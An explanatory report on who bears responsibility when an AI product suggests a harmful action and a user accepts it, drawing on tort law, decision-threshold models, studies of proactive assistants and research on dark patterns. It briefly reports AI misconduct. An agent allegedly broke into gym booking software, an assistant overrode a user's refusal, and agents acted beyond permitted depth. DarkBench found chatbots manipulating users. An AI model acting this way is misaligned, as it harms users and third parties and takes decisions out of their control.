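# Who is responsible when an AI product suggests a harmful action and the user accepts it

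## What a suggested action is and who is involved

A suggested action is one that a software product proposes without being asked, and carries out or helps carry out once the user agrees. Products now offer to delete files, send messages, place orders and change prescriptions. Acceptance is the click, keystroke or reply that lets the action go ahead. If the action then does harm, responsibility is hard to assign because the product proposed it and the user agreed to it.

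In an invented example, staff at an accounting firm use an AI office assistant with access to the shared drive. The assistant, unprompted, offers to delete 4,000 files it describes as duplicates, and an employee clicks Accept. Most of the files are duplicates, but some are the only copies of a client's records, and the client loses $100,000. To keep the example simple, nobody means any harm, and the assistant deletes exactly the files on its list.

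### The parties

The employee is the user, the person who sees the suggestion and accepts or refuses it. The client is the victim. Sometimes one person is both. If the assistant had deleted the employee's own holiday photographs, the employee would also have borne the loss. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, distinguishes people who chose to rely on an AI system from people who had no choice, such as a cyclist hit by a semi-autonomous car. Someone who chose the system and was well informed about its limits can adjust how much to trust it, so Herbosch would leave more of the loss with that person. The cyclist can't make that adjustment, and neither could the client, who may not have known that the firm used an assistant.

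The accounting firm is the employer. It brought in the assistant, gave it permission to delete files and decided what to back up. It may also be liable for what the employee did. Under the rule of *respondeat superior*, an employer may be liable for torts (wrongful acts or omissions for which a court can order compensation) that its employees commit in the course of their work. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) gives the example of an employee who negligently crashes a company car on company business. Tidying the firm's shared drive looks like company business too, so the client has good reason to seek compensation from the firm rather than the employee, who probably cannot pay $100,000.

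The supplier is the company that builds or offers the product. Often several companies share that role. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* lists a model maker, a cloud provider and a company that customized and deployed the agent, alongside the user who gave it a task. Where the difference matters, this report calls the company that built the system the developer and the company that offers it to customers the deployer. Herbosch uses "deployer" more broadly, for anyone who puts an AI system to use, including a doctor who uses one to analyze scans. By that definition, the accounting firm would also be a deployer.

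The assistant is not a party. Herbosch explains that current law treats AI systems as tools, and that scholars who would make them legal persons have to settle what legal capacity they would have, where their money would come from and which human would represent them. The $100,000 therefore has to come from a person or a company. Otherwise the client bears the loss by default, because a loss stays with whoever suffered it unless a liability rule shifts it.

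### Three ways an action can start

The same 4,000 files could have been lost after a request instead of a suggestion. For example, the employee could have typed "delete the duplicates on the shared drive," and the assistant could have made mistakes while doing it. The assistant would then only have been carrying out an action the employee chose.

Or the employee could have given the agent a goal, such as freeing up space, and let the agent decide how to do it. Axios reports such a case from Australia, where a man told his AI agent to get him a place in a full gym class. The agent allegedly chose to do so by breaking into the gym's reservation software and taking someone else's place. *Knowing Isn't Understanding* (2026), a paper on AI systems that take initiative, links new risks to agents that decide how to proceed. They may persist with a goal too long, take irreversible steps, or pursue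 objectives that do not match the user's.

In the file case, the product proposed the deletion without being asked, and the employee may never have thought about duplicates before then. This report uses "suggested action" only for actions that a product proposes in this way. A proactive agent is a system that offers or starts actions without waiting for an instruction, and phones already have mild versions. *Samsung is working on making Now Nudge more useful* (Shaik, 2026) describes Samsung's Now Nudge, which draws on the user's apps to offer suggestions that fit the context.

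The boundary needs some care, because a product can speak first without having decided anything. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of the research, set four conditions for a proactive intervention:

- The system introduces something that the current instruction does not entail, such as a new subgoal, a moment to act or a step that affects the outside world.
- It has an alternative, which may be silence.
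- It chooses on the basis of what it infers about the user's aims, the surroundings and the consequences.
- Its objective includes a benefit that the user would endorse or that serves a shared task.

A reminder that the user scheduled fails this test because the user's rule already set the timing. A choice of wording or search method within a job the user has already ordered also fails. The assistant's offer to delete passes because no instruction called for a clean-up and the assistant could have stayed silent. If the firm's administrator had scheduled a monthly sweep for duplicates, an identical box on the employee's screen would have resulted from the firm's decision.

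The test is relative to the instruction, so there is no sharp line between a request and a suggestion. A vaguer instruction leaves more of the action for the product to determine. An employee who types "tidy up the drive" has asked for something, but hardly for the deletion of 4,000 files that the product then offers. Tang and colleagues hold that planning alone does not move the initiative from the user to the system, but their definition also covers an external action that the instruction did not entail.

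A suggested action also includes a pause between the proposal and its execution. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026) describes a test bed for proactive assistants that builds this pause into the software. A simulated user can accept or reject a proposal only while it is waiting for review, and is instructed to reject proposals that are vague or misread the situation. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026), a study of an AI that helps people explore a content feed, lists "options, not actions" among its design choices, so nothing changes until the user clicks.

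The case is different when an agent acts without anyone accepting the action. *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* (Plumb, 2026) reports an August survey of organizations that deploy autonomous agents. Of the respondents, 56 percent already allowed some changes to live systems after automated checks alone or were building toward that within a year, down from 75 percent in July. If the assistant had deleted the files overnight under such a setting, no user would have accepted the deletion, and the client's dispute would be with the supplier and whoever at the firm switched the setting on.

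Agents that act were common in large companies by late 2026. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026) present a McKinsey survey in *The state of AI in 2026* in which 40 percent of respondents from organizations with revenues above $1 billion reported scaling AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Many firms still restricted what their agents could do. According to PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026), 90 percent of retailers limited their agents to looking things up.

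### Blame, fault and the duty to pay

People who ask who was responsible may want to know who deserves blame, who was legally at fault or who has to pay, and the answers can differ.

Moral blame depends on what a person knew, intended and could have done. An exhausted employee who clicked Accept on the fortieth prompt of the day may deserve little of it. Legal fault depends on an external standard of conduct. *CACI No. 401. Basic Standard of Care* (2024), a model jury instruction from the Judicial Council of California, defines negligence as doing something that a reasonably careful person would not do in the same situation, or failing to do something that such a person would do. The exhausted employee may fall short of that standard despite honestly trying their best. A person or firm that did nothing wrong can still have a duty to pay. The firm could train and supervise its staff well and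 still owe the client compensation for one employee's carelessness.

Negligence is the ordinary route from fault to payment, and a claimant has to prove four elements: duty, breach, causation and damage.

Duty means that the defendant owed the claimant some care. The Congressional Research Service notes that motorists owe reasonable care to pedestrians, while doctors generally owe their patients a stricter, professional standard. An accounting firm clearly has a duty to look after its client's records. It is more debatable whether the supplier also owes a duty to the firm's client.

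Breach is a failure to take the care the defendant owed. The employee may have breached their duty by not opening any of the files. The supplier may have breached its duty by releasing a duplicate detector it had barely tested, or by making the deletion permanent.

Causation has two parts. The loss must not have happened but for the breach, and the link must be direct enough, which typically means that the defendant could reasonably have anticipated such an injury. The but-for test applies to the careless part of the conduct, which in the file case is skipping the check. Suppose that 40 of the 4,000 files had no duplicate. An employee who opened 20 files at random would have missed all 40 about 82 percent of the time. A fairly careful employee would probably have clicked Accept too, so a claimant might struggle to show that skipping the check made the difference. California words the causation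 test differently for jurors. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), the defendant's negligence must have been "a substantial factor" in causing the harm, which leaves room for a second negligent party.

Damage means a kind of injury that the law recognizes, and a $100,000 loss does not automatically qualify. Courts have been less willing to consider negligence claims for pure economic loss, such as lost revenue, than for personal injury or property damage, according to the Congressional Research Service. Herbosch adds that product liability law consistently restricts recovery for such losses. Whether deleted records are property damage or pure economic loss could therefore decide the client's case against the supplier before a court considers the user's acceptance of the suggestion. The client may at least have a contract claim against the firm.

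Under strict liability, someone injured by a defective product can recover from a commercial seller without proving that the seller was negligent. One reason courts give is that a business can often bear the loss, or insure against it, more easily than a consumer can. Justia's *The Expansion of Tort Liability in the United States* records the common nickname "liability without fault," which can mislead, because the claimant must still show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Products that work properly can also hurt people. A torts text on Open Casebook gives the example of a driver who crashed into a bicycle shop in a car that apparently had nothing wrong with it. Similarly, the client could not win on the bad outcome alone and would have to prove, for instance, a design defect, which is a fault in the assistant's design that made it unreasonably dangerous.

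How far strict liability will apply to AI companies is disputed. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose it on AI makers under current law, at least if judges see AI as socially useful. Without strict liability, claimants would have to show that a company was careless in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards.

### Two simple answers

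In the file case, the employee agreed to delete duplicates, and that agreement did not extend to a client's only copies. The employee could have refused, which would have saved the files, but the client never agreed to anything. Tang and colleagues build a similar limit into their model of a proactive agent. Their system treats an ordinary acceptance only as feedback for updating its estimate of what the user wants. It keeps permission in a separate record of authorized objects, purposes, actions and expiry, which only a verified act of consent or revocation can change. A record that read "duplicates on the shared drive" would not cover a client's only copies. Accepting a suggestion is also weaker evidence of a considered choice than it looks, because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion instead of checking for oneself.

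The opposite answer is that the product is responsible because it suggested the deletion. Without the suggestion, the employee would probably have left the files alone, and the supplier was better placed than the employee to know how often its duplicate detector goes wrong. But making a suggestion is not wrong in itself. A colleague who suggests deleting duplicates is not responsible for every consequence, and the employee may have had information unavailable to the assistant, such as which client had handed over its only originals. Herbosch accepts that nobody can sensibly check every output, because doing so would destroy much of an AI agent's usefulness, but would still bar deployers, including users, from holding the developer liable for harm due to their own carelessness.

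Under each answer, one party is also entirely at fault, although courts can divide fault by percentage. Both answers leave out the accounting firm, which let an assistant delete files from a drive that held the only copies of a client's records.

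## How a product decides when to suggest and how to ask

Before the deletion box appeared on the employee's screen, the assistant detected a situation (many similar files on the shared drive), inferred a goal the employee might have, estimated how likely that goal was, and chose whether to act, ask or stay silent. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, worked through these steps for LookOut, a Microsoft program that helped people schedule meetings from their email. In a mixed-initiative interface, either the person or the software can start a task.

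LookOut started when the user opened a message. A text classifier trained on about 1,000 sorted messages estimated the probability that the user would want to check the calendar or make an appointment. If the probability was high, LookOut opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment for the user to edit and save. If it was moderate, LookOut asked first. If it was low, LookOut did nothing, though the user could still start it by clicking an icon. When the program could not work out a date and time, it showed the most likely week instead of guessing. Horvitz drew from this the general principle that software should do less under uncertainty, but do it correctly. The file assistant could have followed the same principle by listing possible duplicates and leaving the deletion to the employee.

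The file assistant could go wrong at any step. Two files with the same name may have different contents, and an employee may be keeping true duplicates as backups. LookOut could make similar mistakes, but they left the user with an unwanted calendar window. The file assistant's mistakes could destroy a client's only copies, so it needs far more confidence before acting.

### Thresholds for acting and asking

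Horvitz calculated how much confidence is enough. Let p be the probability that the user has the goal in question. There are four possible outcomes, because the software either acts or waits and the user either has the goal or does not. Each outcome gets a score for its value to the user, and the software should act when acting has the higher expected score. The two options are equal at the threshold

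p* = H / (H + B)

where H is the harm of acting when the user does not want it, compared with waiting, and B is the benefit of acting when the user does want it, again compared with waiting. If harm and benefit are the same size, the threshold is 50 percent. If the harm is nine times the benefit, it is 90 percent.

The software can also ask the user first. Asking usually scores worse than acting when the user wants the action, because the question takes time, and better when the user does not. Suppose that acting scores 1 if the action is wanted and 0 if it is unwanted, waiting scores 0.4 and 0.8, and asking scores 0.9 and 0.6. If p is the probability that the user wants the action, the software should wait when p is below 29 percent, ask when it is between 29 and 86 percent, and act when it is above 86 percent.

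These thresholds depend on the user's circumstances. An unwanted action does more harm to someone who is concentrating on another task, which raises the threshold for acting. The threshold is lower for a user in a hurry, who loses more by not getting help. LookOut also let users set the two thresholds themselves.

Recent systems keep this structure and add to it. *PRISM* (2026) describes an agent that speaks up only if the user probably needs help and would probably accept it, and that uses extra computation only on cases close to the threshold. Tang and colleagues include separate penalties for interrupting, questioning, acting wrongly and exposing private information. Horvitz's calculation allows software to act without asking if the probability is high enough. Tang and colleagues rule this out at any probability if the software does not know whether it has authorization, although it may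 still ask for it.

### Approving an action and failing to object

The engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a ten-level scale of automation in 1978 that separates two arrangements which can look alike on a screen. SKYbrary, an aviation safety site, words the middle of the scale roughly as follows:

- **Level 4:** the computer recommends one way to do the task.
- **Level 5:** the computer carries out its recommendation if the human approves.
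- **Level 6:** the computer gives the human a limited time to veto the action, then goes ahead.
- **Level 7:** the computer goes ahead and then informs the human.

A box that reads "Delete 4,000 duplicates?" with an Accept button is at level 5. A box that reads "Deleting 4,000 duplicates in 60 seconds" with a Cancel button is at level 6. If the employee is at lunch, the product deletes the files only in the second case. There is also no clear acceptance to examine afterwards in that case, since a missing click could mean that the employee agreed, hesitated or was out of the room.

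*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) uses a shorter scale with three depths of intervention. An agent can prepare material without showing it, suggest something for review, or act without further confirmation. The paper argues that the right depth depends on the task as well as the user. A programmer may let an agent edit test code freely but insist on reviewing changes to the application. The accounting firm might let its assistant clear temporary files unasked but never touch client folders.

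### A rule for suggesting

For a level 5 suggestion, Horvitz's comparison comes down to five quantities. Let p now be the chance that the suggestion is right, b the benefit of a right one, c the average loss from a wrong one, d the chance that the user catches a wrong one, and i the cost of interrupting. A right suggestion brings b, assuming that the user accepts it. A wrong one does damage only if the user misses the mistake, which happens with probability (1 − p)(1 − d). Every suggestion costs i, and silence is worth zero. The product should therefore suggest the action only if

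pb − (1 − p)(1 − d)c − i > 0

In the file case, suppose that the list is right 98 percent of the time and that a right list saves the firm $2 in storage and searching. A wrong list costs $500 on average if the employee accepts it, but the employee catches nine in ten. Interrupting the employee costs nothing. The expected benefit is 0.98 × $2, or $1.96, and the expected loss is 0.02 × 0.1 × $500, or $1.00. The suggestion is worth making because its expected net gain is $0.96.

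The client's loss of $100,000 is compatible with an average loss of $500 per wrong list. If one wrong list in 200 destroys records worth $100,000 and the other 199 do no damage, the average is $500.

Small changes in the assumptions can reverse the answer:

| Assumption changed | Expected value per suggestion |
|---|---|
| None | +$0.96 |
| The list is right 95 percent of the time instead of 98 | −$0.60 |
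| The employee spends a minute on the box, at $60 an hour | −$0.04 |
| The assistant deletes without asking | −$8.04 |
| The firm can restore most deleted files, which cuts c to $25 | +$1.91 |

Asking is worth $9.00, the difference between +$0.96 and −$8.04, and all of that value comes from the employee catching mistakes. With the other numbers unchanged, the employee must catch about 80 percent of wrong lists for the suggestion to break even. How often people catch errors has to be measured, and 90 percent is a generous assumption. It is also hard to reconcile with an interruption cost of zero, because checking 4,000 files takes time.

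The catch rate also has to hold for the mistakes that cause the damage. Suppose the employee catches 90 percent of wrong lists overall but always misses the one in 200 that contains irreplaceable records, perhaps because those files look like duplicates. Asking then prevents none of the damage, and the expected value is −$8.04, the same as if the product hadn't asked.

When interruptions have a cost, the rule gives two thresholds of the kind Horvitz described. If each interruption costs $0.50, the assistant should stay silent when its confidence is below about 97.1 percent and ask when it is between 97.1 and 99.9 percent. Above 99.9 percent, deleting without asking is the better choice, but only if the firm has authorized it.

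The burden of interruptions also adds up over a day, so *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) studies agents with an interruption budget, a cap on how many times an agent may ask. It measures success as the reward for completing the task minus a penalty for taking the user's attention, and the penalty is larger for questions of little value. A product should therefore compare a suggestion with the others it could make that day, as well as with staying silent.

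### What happens when a supplier counts acceptances

The rule counts gains and losses to everyone, but a supplier may count only some of them. Suppose it judges its duplicate detector by how many suggestions users accept and pays for none of the damage. It then leaves both c and i out of its calculation, so any suggestion with some chance of acceptance looks worth making.

If a suggestion has a 50 percent chance of being right, and users accept every right suggestion and one in ten wrong ones, they will accept it 55 percent of the time. The supplier therefore expects 0.55 acceptances from showing it, while the expected value to everyone else, using the numbers from the file case, is −$24. With those numbers, the assistant should stay silent when its confidence is below about 96 percent, but a supplier that counts acceptances has no reason to set that threshold.

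Measuring the acceptance rate instead of the number of acceptances would discourage the worst suggestions, but the supplier would still count mistakes that users miss, such as the deletion of the client's only copies, as successes. In the file case, users accept the 98 percent of suggestions that are right and the 0.2 percent that are mistakes they fail to catch, so the acceptance rate is 98.2 percent. If users stopped checking, the acceptance rate would rise to 100 percent while the expected value fell from +$0.96 to −$8.04.

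A supplier has other reasons to be careful, such as its reputation and the risk that customers will cancel. Some developers also publish commitments on what they optimize for. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* states an intention to optimize model responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue. User benefit is a better target than acceptances, but the supplier still needs a way to learn about losses, since a lost file may be discovered months later, at a client's office. The incentive gets worse when a third party pays for particular suggestions, as a drug company once did for alerts in doctors' software.

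### What experiments have found

Users can switch off a product that suggests too much, and *Need Help?* (2024) shows that they quickly notice when one does. In this experiment, 65 students programmed for 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and for 20 minutes with one of three proactive versions. All three versions raised the share of software tests that the students' code passed by about 12 to 18 percent. Two versions waited 20 seconds before offering more suggestions, and 80 and 90 percent of their users preferred them to the ordinary assistant. The third waited only 5 seconds and offered more suggestions at a time. Only 47 percent preferred it, although it improved their results about as much as one of the more popular versions did.

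The students disliked interruptions and irrelevant suggestions. None of those who explained why they disliked the proactive help mentioned incorrect suggestions, possibly because the tasks were so limited. If customers behave the same way, their complaints will push a supplier to reduce i, which customers feel every day, but will do much less to make it prevent rare, serious mistakes.

In *Assistance or Disruption?*, Pu, Xia and colleagues (2025) had 18 participants each use three versions of a programming assistant. The first mostly waited for prompts. The second sent messages and edited code unasked. The third did the same but also showed a moving cursor where it was working and kept its conversations next to the relevant code. On a seven-point scale of disruption, the average ratings were 1.6, 4.6 and 3.8. The visible cursor may have reduced disruption, but the difference between the two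 proactive versions was not statistically significant.

The assistants stepped in unasked 398 times. Participants used 53 percent of these interventions and ignored or did not notice 35 percent, while 12 percent disrupted their work. They welcomed help after running a program, when there was an error message to discuss, but wanted less of it while writing code. Pausing was a poor signal that someone needed help, because people who stopped typing were often thinking. Participants thought proactive help was more efficient, but task completion times did not differ significantly between the versions.

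Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, took the question out of the laboratory. For five days, 15 professional developers did their normal work in an editor made by JetBrains, the software company where two of the researchers worked. The editor offered suggestions for improving code at three kinds of moments:

| Moment | Offers | Opened | Dismissed |
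|---|---|---|---|
| After the developer committed (saved and recorded) finished changes | 155 | 52% | Not among the headline results |
| After the developer gave the AI an ambiguous instruction | 35 | 46% | 23% |
| After the developer rejected an AI edit | 39 | 31% | 62% |

One developer said an offer right after a rejection felt "like advertisement". These percentages stayed stable over the five days, but the number of active machines fell from 18 to 8, so the people who liked the feature least may have left.

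Developers can also open a suggestion without trusting it. Only 27 percent of the developers rated the suggestions as reliable, and 47 percent felt comfortable accepting them. A supplier that judged the suggestions by counting clicks would have rated them more highly than its users did.

People dealt with proactive suggestions faster than with answers they had asked for, averaging 45 seconds against 101 in Kuo and colleagues' study and about 19 against 35 in Pu and colleagues' study. The researchers take this as a sign of efficiency, since a well-timed suggestion concerns something already on the user's mind. But in Kuo and colleagues' study, timing stopped when the developer clicked Accept or Copy, so less careful checking would also have shortened the times. There is some reason to suspect this, because half of Pu and colleagues' participants came to rely on the AI to write the code while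 they observed and reviewed, and one noticed paying less attention to what it wrote.

Proactive help does not always annoy people. In *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026), 30 participants used an assistant that adapted its support to them. In interviews, they generally did not find it disruptive, and several compared it to a supportive companion. How an assistant intervenes may therefore matter more than whether it waits for a request.

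An assistant seems to do more lasting damage to trust by going beyond what the user has permitted than by making a badly timed offer. Oh and colleagues gave 30 people scenarios about a proactive assistant. Trust fell sharply after the assistant intervened more deeply than permitted just once, even though its work was correct, and good behavior afterwards did not necessarily restore that trust. Participants often accepted work that the assistant had prepared while they were away, even when it needed correcting.

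The same researchers tested 23 combinations of AI models and supporting software in simulated scenarios lasting 7 to 10 days. Skill at the task correlated only weakly with staying within the user's preferred depth (r = 0.34), so a supplier cannot assume that a more capable assistant will overstep less. A supplier also cannot easily rely on another AI to check for overstepping. When language models scored the simulated users' trust, the scores mostly reflected competent work and gave little weight to oversteps.

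These experiments provide evidence about interruption and preference, but little about the term in the rule that represents the most serious harm. Their participants mostly worked with code they could test or revert, and none risked losing a client's only records. The scenario study comes closest, but its participants judged descriptions of events and didn't have to live with the consequences.

### How the question should look

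Design guidance covers much of what the experiments measured. Microsoft's *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (2019) contains 18 recommendations, including making clear how often the system may be wrong. *39 Principles for Designing Human–AI Interaction* summarizes Google's PAIR Guidebook and principles from IBM as advice to set expectations, show where information came from and design for imperfection. These recommendations can conflict. For example, a box that explains everything takes longer to read. For that reason, Microsoft warns designers in *Guidelines for human-AI interaction design* against using its list as a simple checklist.

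Microsoft advises designers to time interruptions by the user's current task and surroundings. LookOut, for example, waited longer before offering help with longer emails, because Horvitz found that people wanted more time with them first. Timing is harder in group conversations. For *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026), 89 people held group chats, wrote messages that an AI could usefully have added, and marked where each belonged. They could also mark that a message should not appear at all. A product also needs the option to make no suggestion. For the accounting firm, the last hour before a tax deadline would be a bad time for a suggestion, but the end of a project might be a good one, because the employee is already sorting files then.

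**Effect and scope.** The word "duplicates" gave the employee the assistant's conclusion without the evidence for it. A better box might read: "Move 4,000 files from 31 client folders to the recycle bin? They match other files by name and size. Contents not compared." The employee would then know what would happen, where, and how far to trust the list. Microsoft's guideline on conveying consequences does not quite cover this. *Scope services when in doubt*, a page of Microsoft's current toolkit, applies that guideline to how a user's actions will change the system's future behavior, not to what accepting a suggestion will do to the user's files.

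Splitting up a large action also makes it easier to judge. A developer who tried an early version of the JetBrains feature wanted smaller steps because accepting everything at once felt too risky. The assistant in *Need Help?* let students preview a change and accept only part of it. Offering the 4,000 files folder by folder would give the employee a similar choice but interrupt them more often.

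If the user doesn't respond to a suggestion, the product should not do anything irreversible. LookOut asked its question, waited for a while and disappeared if the user didn't answer. The preselected option in a box also affects what people choose, so a deletion box should not preselect Accept.

**Easy refusal.** Horvitz wanted users to be able to turn down help with little effort, and LookOut understood "no," "not now" and "go away." The product also has to respect the refusal. One of Pu and colleagues' participants told the assistant that they would write a line of code themselves, but the assistant replied that it would write the line, and did. A refusal may mean very little about the suggestion. The JetBrains developers often turned offers down because they were switching tasks, not because they disapproved.

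Microsoft recommends making it easy to recover when the AI is wrong. In the file case, easy recovery helps more than any improvement to the wording. When it cuts the average loss to $25, the suggestion has a positive expected value of $1.46 ($1.96 minus $0.50), even if the employee never catches a mistake. But a recycle bin with a 30-day limit would not be enough if the client asks for its records after six weeks.

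If an employee accepts an assistant's suggestion to delete files, a log entry that reads "employee deleted 4,000 files" is true but leaves out the suggestion. A useful record would show that the assistant proposed the deletion, what prompted the proposal, which files were on the list, what the confirmation box displayed and how the employee responded. Such logging is feasible. *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026) reports a seven-day study in which the software recorded people's settings, keystrokes and interactions with each unrequested suggestion. Keystroke logs would be excessive in an accounting firm, but the other entries would settle many arguments about what happened.

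Showing why a product stayed silent can also be worthwhile. *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026) describes a study in which 16 people could inspect an assistant's decisions to intervene or stay silent, and adjust how much initiative it took.

### Developers' rules for their models

AI developers also publish rules for how their models should behave. One of these, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), includes an example similar to the file case, in which a user asks an assistant to "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. OpenAI treats this as a misunderstanding of the user's goal. It wants the model to work out which actions depend on assumptions about that goal and ask questions where appropriate. It also calls for extra care with effects that are hard to reverse, such as deleting a file.

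That example starts with a request, however vague. When the product makes a suggestion unprompted, the model has no instruction and so has even less evidence of what the user wants. The reasons for care are therefore stronger when the product suggests a deletion.

OpenAI replaced this version in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Under the new version, models should account for the foreseeable consequences of their actions and strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A box that hides how the assistant identified duplicates falls short of that standard, even if the employee is free to refuse. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz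 (2026) finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and criticizes many of its new examples because their answers are obvious and give little help with hard cases. Whether to suggest deleting files that are 98 percent likely to be duplicates is one such hard case.

Published rules also describe a developer's aims, which may differ from what its products do. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 version that its production models did not yet fully reflect the document. Suppliers can add controls outside the model. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes custom rules set by the user and a separate check before an agent acts, both for OpenAI's always-on agents, called dots. A separate check could help the accounting firm if the check compared the contents of the files, but it would allow the same deletion if it only confirmed that the employee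 had clicked Accept.

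## How defaults, wording and layout change what people accept

The employee could have seen the offer to delete 4,000 files in a box with two equal buttons and a link to the list of files. The box could also have had a large blue Accept button, a faint "Not now" and no list. The files and the risk would have been the same, but more employees would probably have accepted the second version.

Changes to defaults, wording or layout are nudges if they shift people's choices without removing any option. They become dark patterns when they steer people into choices they would not make if properly informed and free to choose. A blue button could be either, depending on what it promotes and what the rest of the box hides.

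### How presentation changes a choice

A default is the outcome that follows if a person does nothing. *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan et al., 2019) discusses three reasons why people stay with defaults: switching takes effort, people read the default as a recommendation, and they may see it as something they already have and would lose by switching. A deletion box uses a default if it preselects Accept, so that pressing Enter deletes the files. A 60-second countdown to deletion is a stronger default because the files are deleted even if the user presses nothing.

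Effort affects choices even when there is no default. If accepting takes one click but viewing the list takes five, accepting carelessly is easier for the employee than making an informed decision. Refusing can also be harder than accepting. An employee who wants no more clean-up offers may have to find a setting three menus deep, while clicking Accept closes the box at once.

An AI suggestion implies a recommendation even if the buttons are neutral. The employee may reasonably assume that the assistant had a good reason for the suggestion, especially if its earlier ones were right. A "Recommended" label or a confident word such as "duplicates" strengthens that impression.

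Urgent wording gives the user a reason to decide before checking. "Your drive is 98 percent full" may be useful, but "Delete now to avoid losing work" is misleading if the drive has months of space left. Even an accurate warning can leave out an easier solution, such as moving a few large videos.

Asking repeatedly makes a user more likely to accept at some point, even if no single request is persuasive. Suppose a box asks an employee to approve deleting files and reappears after each refusal. If the employee has a 10 percent chance of accepting each time, perhaps because of haste or a misplaced click, and the chances are independent, the probability that they approve the deletion within five appearances is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent.

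Buttons can differ in size, color and wording. A refusal button that reads "No, keep my drive cluttered" makes refusing sound foolish, a technique designers call confirmshaming.

Chatbots often end a reply by offering to do something else, such as "Would you like me to email this summary to the client?" The default is safe, since nothing happens if the user ignores the offer. But the user can accept with one word, while a careful answer may require asking about the exact text, the address and the attachments. The offer also comes right after an answer the user may have found helpful, which could make the action seem equally reliable. Showing the finished email and its recipient before sending it would remove much of the risk and add one click.

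### How large the effects are

Researchers often report the effects of nudges as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations. Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 studies of defaults and found an average d of 0.68. *The Effectiveness of Nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) combined more than 400 results for many kinds of nudges and found an average d of 0.43. Nudges that changed the structure of a decision, such as its default, generally worked better than those that only provided information.

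Publication bias may have inflated these averages, because small studies with striking results are more likely to be published than small studies that find no effect. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed Mertens and colleagues' data in *No Evidence for Nudging After Adjusting for Publication Bias*. After they corrected for this bias, the average d fell to 0.04, with a plausible range from zero to 0.14.

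The estimates have very different implications for a suggestion that 20 percent of people would accept from a neutral box:

| Estimate | Average d | Approximate acceptance with the nudge |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults (Jachimowicz and colleagues) | 0.68 | 46% |
| All nudges (Mertens and colleagues) | 0.43 | 35% |
| All nudges, corrected for publication bias (Maier and colleagues) | 0.04 | 21% |

Maier and colleagues also found that effects varied widely between studies, so some nudges may work well even if the corrected average is close to zero.

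DellaVigna and Linos (2022) avoided much of the problem in *RCTs to Scale* by obtaining the full records of two large American nudge units, which test behavioral ideas for government agencies. The records covered 126 randomized trials, both published and unpublished, with about 23 million people. The units' nudges raised the share of people who took the desired action by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 points in a set of trials from academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 percent of the gap to selective publication, which small samples made worse, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges.

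New wording in a deletion box is probably closer to the nudge units' trials, which mostly changed letters, emails and other messages, and rarely defaults. Preselecting Accept is closer to the studies of defaults, where the evidence for a large effect is better, although publication bias may inflate that estimate too. Even an increase of 1.4 percentage points means 14,000 more acceptances if a supplier shows the box to a million people.

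A supplier can test a design on its own users instead of relying on averages from studies of pensions, food or energy use. In an A/B test, it shows two versions of a box to randomly chosen users and compares how they respond. A supplier that has run such a test and chosen the version with more acceptances can hardly call the increase unforeseeable. However, the test doesn't show which acceptances were mistakes, because no count of acceptances can.

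### Experiments on dark patterns

*Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021) tested designs that work against people, whereas nudge studies usually test designs meant to help them. The researchers told a representative sample of about 2,000 Americans that they had been automatically enrolled in an identity theft protection plan, then varied how hard it was to decline. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, participants believed their own money was at stake, but the researchers never charged them and later explained the deception.

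The control group could simply accept or decline. The mild version labeled acceptance as the recommended option, hid refusal behind "Other options" and, if people still refused, asked them to choose a reason. The aggressive version added pages of information with a timer that kept participants from moving on, and then a confusingly worded final question.

Strahilevitz gave the results in slides for California's privacy regulator, CPPA (2022). In the control group, 11 percent accepted the plan, compared with 26 percent in the mild group and 42 percent in the aggressive group. Counting people who abandoned the survey as refusals lowers the last two figures to 25 and 37 percent. The larger drop in the aggressive group suggests that its design drove some people away.

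The aggressive version also angered people more than the mild one did, so a supplier that relies on complaints to find bad designs could miss the mild ones. Luguri and Strahilevitz conclude that mild dark patterns may be more profitable, because they increase sales without losing the company much goodwill. Less educated participants were also significantly more susceptible to the mild version than well-educated ones.

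A second experiment tested individual techniques. Hidden information, trick questions and obstacles to refusal were especially effective, while messages urging people to act immediately did not increase acceptance. In both experiments, a higher price made little difference once a dark pattern was in use. For the file assistant, these results suggest that a warning such as "contents not compared" in tiny gray print is a greater concern than an exclamation mark. They may not carry over fully, because the participants were answering a survey about an unfamiliar service, while the employee was using a familiar tool at work.

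### Manipulation by chatbots and agents

A chatbot can steer people through its wording alone. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built *DarkBench*, a set of 660 prompts that tests for six kinds of manipulative behavior, including favoring the developer's own products and encouraging users to keep chatting. Across 14 language models, such behavior appeared in 48 percent of responses on average. The most common kind, at 79 percent, was "sneaking," in which a model changes the meaning of a text while summarizing or rewording it. Language models scored the responses, so the rates depend on how those models scored them, and newer models may behave differently. *DarkBench* did not test whether the responses changed anyone's decision.

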